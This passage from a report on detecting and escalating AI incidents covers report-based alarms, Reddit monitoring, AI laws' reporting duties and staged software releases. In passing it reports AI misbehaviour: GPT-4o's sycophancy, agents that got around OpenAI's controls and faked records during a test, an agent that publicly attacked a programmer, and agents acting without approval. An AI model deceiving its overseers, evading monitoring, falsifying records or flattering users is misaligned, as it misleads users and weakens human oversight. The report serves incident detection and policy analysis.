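It makes sense to start with a low multiple, because waiting for stronger evidence took about 26 times as many reports and found a group at only slightly higher risk. But a quick alarm can flag groups with little extra risk. In another simulation, where applicants with the worst finances complained most, the quicker test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports at a multiple of 1.6, and the groups it identified had a true risk only 1.05 times the average. The betting test needed 1,688 reports but found groups at 1.71 times the average risk.

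Some groups may also report harm more readily than others. If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times what we would expect, and its members report harm at most 1.25 times as readily as the average person, then its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. But we can't determine the 1.25 from the reports alone.

The method also requires knowing who uses the system, and outsiders seldom know this. It can't detect a fault that harms every group equally, as GPT-4o's flattery may have done.

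### Detecting harm from Reddit posts

People often describe their experiences online without reporting them to anyone. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The researchers built a monitoring method called PuLSE to see whether anyone could have noticed the problem at the time. It identifies topics that recur in the posts and raises an alarm if one becomes at least 5% more common than before, using a test that accounts for constant checking. PuLSE could have raised an alarm about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update.

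When the program used topics it had learned from posts up to March 2023, it never raised an alarm about therapy. The early version of the topic was probably too weak for the program to recognise later posts. A monitor can therefore fail without any sign of a fault, because people have started to describe their experiences differently.

The October date is also a best case, because the researchers chose to test therapy knowing it had become important. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time, and it's doubtful that anyone would have treated that as a warning. Growth in therapy posts also doesn't show that anyone was harmed, only that more people were exposed to a particular risk.

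Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched more widely, using a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted these into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Because the total grew throughout the period, they looked for subcategories that grew faster than the rest, which is similar to using the PRR.

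Posts about AI agents taking actions that users hadn't approved rose steeply in early 2026, as more people began to use agents. Posts from people grieving for a lost AI companion came in bursts, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and February 2026, when it retired the model for good. These effects were visible within days, while press reports and incident databases usually take much longer.

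The filter that selected the posts was less accurate than it appears. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts it had accepted and found that 35 were about AI harms, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts were not. They also checked 50 rejected posts, found one that was relevant, and reported that the filter caught 97% of relevant posts. But it rejected more than five million posts in all. If one in 50 of those was relevant, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80%. An estimate that depends on a single post is very uncertain, but 97% is probably too high.

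If the filter's error rate is steady, a sudden increase would still show, so the filter may be good enough for early warning. It is much less suitable for estimating how many people a fault has harmed.

### What distorts the reports

Publicity can make reports rise when harm does not. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 people a week and 1% of them report it, producing ten reports. If a newspaper covers the fault and the reporting rate rises to 5%, the company will receive 25 reports a week even if it has halved the harm. One way to check is to ask when each event happened. If many of the new reports describe events from before the article, the increase is probably due to more people reporting harm rather than more people suffering it.

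Some faults spread more easily on social media than others. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's sycophancy affected people of all kinds and was easy to turn into a funny or shocking post. They contrast it with Reddit accounts of people developing spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation, which led to magazine articles but no comparably quick response from OpenAI, perhaps because long individual stories seemed less like evidence of a general fault. Delusions are also harder to fix than a bad update, so publicity may not fully explain the difference in OpenAI's response.

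Complaints also leave out satisfied users. In the study of the ChatGPT forum, about 20% of posts about therapy also described how ChatGPT had helped the poster personally, compared with 1.8% of posts overall. Some of these people surely benefited. But a company that counted only complaints would have missed most signs of how many people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for therapy, and would have had no reason to check whether it was safe for them.

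Harm to bystanders is easy to miss too. More than 70% of the harms in Rowe and colleagues' collection affected the person who wrote the post. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, so a fault that mainly affects older people or non-English speakers might produce few posts.

Privacy protections make it harder to investigate the reports that do arrive. Limits on reading users' conversations slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025. Drug regulators also have to balance privacy against safety monitoring. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency has published guidance on which personal details senders must hide in side-effect reports while keeping the information needed to monitor safety.

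Someone also has to review what the tests flag. EMA received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, and its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. That year, the EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 of which EMA's staff had validated. That is about 36 detailed reviews for each signal EMA's staff validated. A permanent team of trained reviewers can handle that ratio, but company engineers who check alarms between other tasks may not look closely at the next alarm after seeing 35 false ones.

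### Errors in public incident data

Outsiders who want to know whether incidents are becoming more severe often rely on the AI Incident Database. MIT uses a tool to rate the severity of the database's entries. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reports that spot checks suggested around 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two points away from the one a person would give. The scale in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm, so a two-point error covers half its range.

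Such errors can exaggerate the number of very severe incidents, because there are usually more incidents just below the top level than at it. Suppose 200 incidents should be rated 4 and 20 should be rated 5. If the tool wrongly raises a tenth of the 4s to 5 and lowers a fifth of the 5s, it will report 36 incidents at level 5 instead of 20.

A rising trend may still be real if the tool's errors stay the same from year to year. But the tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, and a new version might rate the same incidents differently. Anyone comparing years would have to rate the old incidents again with the new model, or they could mistake the effect of an update for a change in the incidents.

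Mylius calls the trends only "illustrative" pending further checks. Some of the largest disagreements between the tool and human reviewers came from sparse or inconsistent press reports, a problem that a better model could not fully correct. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which reviews more than 750 incidents, similarly treats some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm as unavoidable.

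## Thresholds for passing an incident to a higher authority

Staff dealing with a growing incident may need help from someone who can do more about it, such as a senior manager, a regulator or another country's government. An escalation threshold is a stated condition under which they must pass the incident to a higher authority. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that staff must do this early enough for the authority to help contain the harm. But if staff report every fault, the authority will have little time for the important ones.

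Suppose 1,000 faults a year each harm at least ten people, and ten of those harm at least 1,000. If companies must report a fault once it has harmed ten people, the authority gets 1,000 reports, 990 of them about faults that would never have harmed 1,000. If companies wait until a fault has harmed 1,000 people, the authority gets only ten reports, but they come too late to help the first 1,000 victims of each fault. To avoid this trade-off, a rule must use something other than the number of victims so far, such as whether the fault has reached a second country.

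### How health and finance do it

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on when a country must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak or other health emergency. British guidance on the rules, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), lists four diseases that require notification without an assessment: smallpox, polio, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. British officials must notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming a case of any of these. Cholera, yellow fever and several other diseases always require an assessment, but not always a notification. Countries must also assess any other event that could matter internationally, including a chemical or radiological one.

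The assessment consists of four questions, set out in Annex 2 of the regulations, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification. An unusual illness that could cross borders therefore qualifies even if it hasn't made anyone seriously ill. The amended rules, in a text from the Council of the EU, give a country 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO. If notification isn't required, officials must reassess when they learn more.

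These questions leave a lot to judgement, and a government that fears travel bans has a reason to play an outbreak down. The fourth question partly counters this by making the risk of travel bans a reason to notify.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, relies more on numerical thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, two or more EU countries affected, and a cost of more than €100,000. A bank can check most of these against its own records without having to interpret the word "serious".

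DORA also requires firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause. If a bank's payment app fails three times because of one bug, and each failure affects a different 40,000 customers, the bank has to treat the failures as one incident affecting 120,000. Counted separately, each failure would be below the client threshold.

### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three require developers to report the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

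- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

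Only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets two separate reporting duties. Under *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, must report incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

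| Law | What starts the clock | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
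| Illinois | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | Provider or, in some cases, deployer becomes aware | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect yet |
| EU, Article 55 | Not a fixed period | Without undue delay | None | In force |

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by existing product-safety laws. It is less clear whether the delay covers the reporting duty in Article 73, which was originally due to start in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the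 delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are in Chapter III, so companies probably won't have to report much under it before the new dates.

The difference between "discovering" an incident and having a "reasonable belief" that one occurred could matter more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. A company in California that is still investigating can argue that it hasn't discovered an incident yet. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once a company knows enough to believe one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor had proposed California's 15 days and its requirement of a definite incident, but legislators secured the stricter version.

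The length of a reporting deadline matters most when a fault spreads quickly. If daily harm doubles every day, it will be eight times as high at the end of a 72-hour deadline as at the start. At the end of a 15-day deadline, it would be 32,768 times as high, provided the fault can still reach new people. If daily harm doubles every week, it rises only 1.3-fold in 72 hours and 4.4-fold in 15 days.

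Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report and requires the authority to act within seven days of receiving one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report as an early warning system for harmful patterns. This description is optimistic, because the duty usually begins only after someone has suffered serious harm.

### Testing a threshold on ten incidents

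Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether such rules would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed their own test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten cases and compared it with the laws as they stood in April 2026. It has eight criteria, applied in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
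3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
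7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident is escalated if it meets one of the conditions for immediate escalation, or if it is severe and needs international containment. Less serious incidents with international relevance, and instructive near misses, lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. Other incidents lead to neither escalation nor an alert.

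| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code | Escalate |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| The Pravda network's attempts to plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents | Alert |
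| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israeli military systems reportedly used to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The Moltbook case shows why near misses need their own criterion. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, but an attacker who found the same weakness could have caused much more harm.

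Ten incidents are too few to show that the test is reliable. Even a test that misclassified a quarter of all incidents would have about a 6% chance of getting ten random ones right. Gomez and colleagues chose mostly prominent incidents rather than a random sample, so the exercise provides little evidence of how many ordinary incidents would be escalated unnecessarily. They also judged the results themselves, with no independent list of correct answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions and suggest repeating the exercise with people from several organisations.

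Some of the results don't follow from the written rules. The paper reports that the Grok and psychological-harm cases passed the severity criterion once the researchers grouped the individual harms. But it also reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the test has no rule for combining those scores. Both should therefore have been alerts, which would change the totals to three escalations, four alerts and three discards.

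The spying campaign supposedly triggered immediate escalation, but the reason is also unclear. It involved no weapon assistance or stolen weights, and it is a stretch to say that Anthropic lost control of a model because customers misused it. Escalation was probably the right result in all three cases, but if assessors have to depart from the rules to reach it, a regulator using the same rules might decide differently.

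### Four reasons the laws miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four causes of under-detection in the existing laws.

Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger calls for earlier action. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. The researchers would require a report before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Similarly, the health regulations require a report after a single case of smallpox.

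The laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time, which misses harms that are serious only in total. DORA has a rule for combining incidents with the same cause, but SB 53 does not. The EU AI Act is a partial exception because it gives companies only two days to report a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

Some legal conditions are too hard to check in time. To decide whether an AI system has breached a law protecting fundamental rights, for example, a company would first have to identify every relevant law and work out what a breach would look like in its data. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes for such conditions before an incident happens.

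SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues criticise these thresholds as clear but too high. They are only partly right, because the thresholds affect reports about catastrophic risks and deception, but a single death or bodily injury is enough to require a report if it results from stolen weights or loss of control.

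The law is also narrower than the paper suggests, because a theft of weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues add property damage, which appears in the law's protections for whistleblowers but not in its section on reporting. A thief could therefore use a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts without making the theft of the weights reportable.

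Lowering the figure of 50 wouldn't solve the main problem either, which is that only certain kinds of failure qualify, however many people are hurt. A catastrophic risk must also involve a model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The fourth cause is that the laws are written for incidents with a beginning and an end. Standing harm, such as the steady harm some chatbot users suffer, has neither. If its existence alone counts as a trigger, the trigger is always active and people stop paying attention to it, but if it doesn't count, the laws leave out one of the risks they are supposed to cover.

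### Monitoring standing harm against a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose setting thresholds for AI incidents the way banks do for fraud. Banks expect some fraud every month, so they compare their losses with a normal level and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

Setting thresholds would take three steps. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI publishes figures on possible signs of mental health emergencies and Anthropic on "disempowerment potential", which overlap but aren't the same. Such categories are easily confused. The paper, for example, describes OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users as including people with suicidal thoughts, whom OpenAI counted separately. Companies would then have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Only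 then could someone set sensible thresholds, such as a sudden rise above the baseline or a smaller rise that lasts for months.

A tolerance based only on the rate of harm would not account for growth in use. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, one in a million does harm, and the tolerance is 1.5 in a million. If use doubles and the rate stays the same, harmful conversations rise from 100 to 200 a day without triggering an alert.

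A moving baseline creates another problem. If the company compares each month with the one before and tolerates a 5% rise, the rate could grow by 4% every month and double about every 18 months without crossing the threshold. A fixed limit on the total would catch both problems. The Bank of England's rules come closer to this because they require firms to define the point at which disruption becomes intolerable.

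Someone has to choose the threshold. If AI companies set their own baselines, a company that starts with a lot of harm could treat that level as normal. Regulators would need the companies' data to set better ones, and Gomez and colleagues think reliable baselines will probably require several developers to pool their figures.

### One incident under every rule

In an invented example, a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue updates its frontier model on a Monday. The new version gives wrong doses for several common medicines. By Friday, the company's chatbot has given them to 200,000 people in France, Germany and the United States, including people in all three US states with frontier AI laws. Sixty have suffered serious injuries, and one has died.

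The table shows what each rule would require if it were in force. The health and financial rules wouldn't legally apply to a chatbot, but their thresholds can still be used for comparison.

| Rule | Report required? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Wrong medical advice isn't weight theft, loss of control, deception or a listed catastrophic risk |
| EU, Article 73 | Probably not | A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system |
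| EU, Article 55 | Yes, without undue delay | It caused a death and serious harm to health, assuming the model has systemic risk |
| Annex 2 health questions | Yes, within 24 hours of assessment | It is serious, unusual and international |
| DORA thresholds | Yes | It exceeds the limits for clients, duration and countries |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | At least an alert | It crosses borders, and would be escalated if assessors rate it severe |

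The three American laws would not require a report, even though there were more than 50 serious injuries. They would require one if the same model had escaped its developer's control and injured one person. If an ambulance service had used the model to rank emergency calls, which the EU lists as a high-risk use, Article 73 would require the system's provider to report the death within ten days.

A report would also depend on someone connecting the injuries to the update. The developer might know about the wrong doses but not the injuries, while each hospital might see one poisoned patient and never learn about the update. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry".

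OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is a harder case under California's law. It caused no reported deaths or injuries and no known billion-dollar loss, so the most relevant category is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and faked some records during a test of hacking skill, not one designed to make them deceive their developer. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

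### The case against wider reporting

One objection to lower thresholds is that officials who receive thousands of minor reports may overlook a serious one, and that staff who write those reports have less time to fix the fault. California's law limits the burden by requiring officials to review every report from a developer while letting them choose which reports from the public to review. This saves time, but the first sign of a fault may well come from a member of the public, whose report officials might not review.

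The burden on companies is a weaker objection to a short first report. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Most of the work is finding out what happened, which a responsible company would do anyway. A 72-hour deadline could still draw engineers and lawyers away from the response, especially at a small company. The American laws partly avoid this problem by covering only frontier models.

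Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them, although the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The penalty for not reporting is also small. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large". Smaller frontier developers face no fine under the law for failing to report.

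Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting has to be mandatory because developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to tell anyone. This is a good argument for requiring reports of a few dangerous events before harm is confirmed. It is less persuasive for minor faults, where the authority may not be able to do anything the developer can't.

Reports can also reveal weaknesses to attackers. California's legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, so it exempted the reports from public-records requests. New York and Illinois did the same. All three states will publish anonymised summaries instead, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

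Secrecy protects a system while its developer repairs it, but it can leave other companies exposed to the same fault. California lets officials pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't require anyone to warn the businesses that use the model. Those businesses may have to learn about the fault from their own customers.

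## Releasing changes in stages

Reporting rules usually apply only after a fault has hurt people. A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before anyone knows about it, because the company gives a change to a small group first and widens the release only if no problem appears.

### How a staged release works

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running large services, describes releasing a change to only a small part of a service. It calls this part the "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. The rest of the service keeps the old version and acts as a control group.

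Before a staged release, engineers decide what would count as a failure. Google advises them to choose perhaps no more than a dozen measures, which should reflect problems users would notice, such as failed or slow requests. Unreliable measures cause false alarms, and staff who see too many may ignore the process or switch it off.

The company then sends a small share of its traffic to the new version. In Google's example, the new version receives 5% of requests and fails on 20% of those, so 1% of all requests fail. The errors are barely visible on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to look at each version separately. They should also compare the two versions over the same period, because a difference between the service before and after the change could have another cause.

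Amazon releases changes in waves of increasing size, each starting with a single server or similar unit, according to AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*. According to an Amazon article quoted by Graphite, the longest wait before continuing a release typically comes after the first regional wave and lasts 12 hours or more. Amazon waits at least two to four hours after each later wave and an hour after each single-server stage. It may also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain kind, before continuing.

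If the new version does about as well as the old one, the company gives it to a larger group and repeats the process. If it does worse, software can restore the old version without waiting for a person to decide, which speeds up the response and limits exposure.

### How many uses it takes to see a fault

Suppose each use of a new version has the same independent chance *p* of causing an event that the company would notice. As with Claude's misrouted requests, the chance of at least one such event in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this reaches 95% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. With a minimum of 100 requests, as in Amazon's example, the company therefore has at least a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects 3% or more of requests, but it would probably miss a much rarer one.

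If a fault harms someone in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the company needs 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one case. If people report only 1 in 50 cases, the company needs 15 million conversations for a 95% chance of at least one report.

In an invented example, a chatbot with this fault holds 100 million conversations a day, people report one in 50 cases, and the company takes two days to stop the fault after the first report.

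| | Release to 1% of users | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the new version each day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Harmful events each day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time until a report is 95% likely | 15 days | 3.6 hours |
| Harmful events by then | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful events while the company responds | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total | 170 | 2,150 |

The small stage reduces harm only after the first report, when the fault does a hundredth as much harm each day while the company works out what to do. It doesn't reduce the harm before then, because the first report takes the same 15 million conversations either way. If software could reverse the change immediately after the first report, both releases would cause about 150 harmful events.

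The drawback of the small stage is a 15-day wait. A company can shorten the wait by widening the release before it is completely sure. If it gives the new version to 1% of users on the first day and 10% on the second, it has an 18% chance of receiving a report on the first day and an 86% chance on the second. By the end of the second day, the chance of at least one report is 89%, and the fault has caused about 110 harmful events.

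Smaller companies have a harder time reaching 15 million conversations. A chatbot that handles a million a day would need more than four years at the 1% stage.

One report is also rarely enough to identify a fault in the new version, because the old version may have caused the same harm. If the old version harms someone in 1 of 100,000 conversations and the new version does so in 2 of 100,000, the company needs about 1.7 million conversations with the new version to have a 95% chance of noticing the difference, even if it sees every case. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and assumes that the company knows the old rate accurately. If people report only one case in 50, the company needs about 85 million conversations.

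### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to businesses that run critical services.

CrowdStrike released some updates to its Falcon software in stages, but not the faulty one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program, including its AI models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, Rapid Response Content, consisted of data files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike treated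 these files as configuration rather than code and did not release them in stages. Customers who had stayed a version behind could therefore still get the faulty file if their version was 7.11 or later.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault came from a feature introduced that February, which defined 21 fields for each detection rule although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The rules used in testing and the first four that CrowdStrike released accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value.

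One of the two new rules CrowdStrike released on 19 July needed a 21st value. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the rule because it also expected 21 values. On customers' computers, the 21st value didn't exist, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't repair the others, because Falcon had saved the file on their disks. Part of Falcon loads very early when Windows starts, so a computer could restart, read the bad file and crash again before downloading a good one.

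Repairing each machine meant starting it in safe mode, a restricted version of Windows, and deleting the file, GeekWire reported. Staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

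Sending the file to even a few computers first would probably have prevented nearly all of this. If the file crashed only half the computers that received it, a first group of ten would have had a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

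Sixteen months later, Cloudflare had a similar failure with a file for a machine-learning system. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model bases its estimate on a list of the request's traits, called features. Cloudflare's software rebuilt this list every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots (Cloudflare, 2025).

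On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that built a list of features began to return duplicates. The list normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it could hold 200. The duplicates pushed the list past that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks.

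Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real people too.

An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but engineers took almost three more hours to stop the bad files. This was partly because they had been changing the database gradually. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that had already been changed. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which made engineers suspect an attack. An attack seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted separately, happened to go down too.

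Staging the database change gave customers little protection because each file it produced still went to the whole network. To limit the harm, Cloudflare would have had to stage the files as well.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released new software in stages but not configuration changes, the same gap that CrowdStrike had. Cloudflare releases software to employees first, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those who use the free service. Each team defines in advance what counts as success, how the release should expand and what to do if it fails. If a stage goes badly, the system automatically restores the old version. In December 2025, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes the same way.

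### Did Cloudflare's changes work?

Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, before it had finished these changes. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program that was supposed to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a bug, it began to delete all customers' blocks, including those still in use. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks.

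Tuber and Trumic say the outage missed most of these customers because the program made its changes one after another. At that speed, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw all the addresses, which gave staff time to act. But the program did not have to pass any check before continuing, and it stopped only because a person found it. Restoring the last addresses took more than four hours after that.

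The faulty program was part of the safety work, since it replaced a risky manual task. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident. Companies should therefore release safety improvements in stages too.

Cloudflare reported in spring 2026 that it had completed the work. A new internal tool, Snapstone, releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and reverses bad ones automatically. Software that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one. If the bot detector has no good file, it lets traffic through without its usual checks. The company also uses AI to review code against its new rules, one of which prohibits the programming shortcut that let the oversized file crash the software.

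Cloudflare predicts that if the November fault happened again, it would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This prediction is believable for a fault that crashes software immediately. However, Cloudflare says only that configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases".

### What stages miss

Waze, a navigation app, estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That is a lot for one precaution, but most incidents would still happen.

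A company can miss a fault during a staged release because it is measuring the wrong thing. In January 2026, Cloudflare updated 1.1.1.1, a free service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The release took about 18 hours to reach 90% of servers, and engineers declared an incident only after that. Neuteboom explains in *What came first* that the update changed the order of the information in some answers. Most software could still read them, but a common Linux function couldn't, and three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly. Cloudflare's servers were still sending answers, so checking those servers for failed requests would probably have found nothing wrong.

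Slow harms violate the assumption that every use carries the same independent risk. If a chatbot takes six weeks of daily conversations to strengthen someone's delusion, a two-week stage can't show the full effect, even with 50 million users. A company could keep a small group on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved. Comparing the two groups might eventually reveal the harm, but most users would already have been exposed to it.

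The first users may also differ from the rest. Employees are convenient because they can report problems directly, but they know the product well and may use unusual settings. In most staff sessions at Anthropic, an internal experiment hid the bug that erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning. Volunteers who like trying new features may include few people who are old, ill or in a crisis. Choosing users at random would solve much of this problem, though a small random group could still include too few people with a rare vulnerability.

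Choosing the first users at random would also spread the risk more fairly. When Cloudflare starts with free customers, they face most of the early failures. That may be reasonable for a hobby website, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the people on the free version may be the ones who can't afford a doctor.

Users may like a harmful change, as they did when OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group. If developers widen a release only when users like it, this kind of fault makes a wider release more likely.

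Some faults appear only at full scale. Google warns that performance problems usually appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet time of day may not reveal them. The Windows defect behind the Outlook outage of 12 November 2026 also appeared only under heavy load. Waymo's confirmation requests caused little trouble when the fleet was small, and testing a similar feature on 1% of today's cars would not show what happens when all of them send requests at once.

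Faults that spread between AI agents are especially easy to miss in a staged release. Suppose a fault passes only between agents running the new version, and each faulty agent would infect two others on average if every agent had that version. When only 1% of agents have it, one contact in 100 is with an agent that can catch the fault, so the reproduction number (the average number of agents each faulty agent infects) falls from 2 to 0.02. The fault can't keep spreading until this number passes 1, which happens when more than half of the agents have the new version. The early stages could therefore look safe, and the fault could spread rapidly when the company moves from 50% to 100%. Testing a closed group in which every agent has the new version would give a better warning.

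The first group can also affect the control group. If the new version slows down a database that both versions use, both perform worse, and comparing them may show no difference. Google therefore recommends watching for shared components and running only one staged release at a time.

### Urgent security fixes

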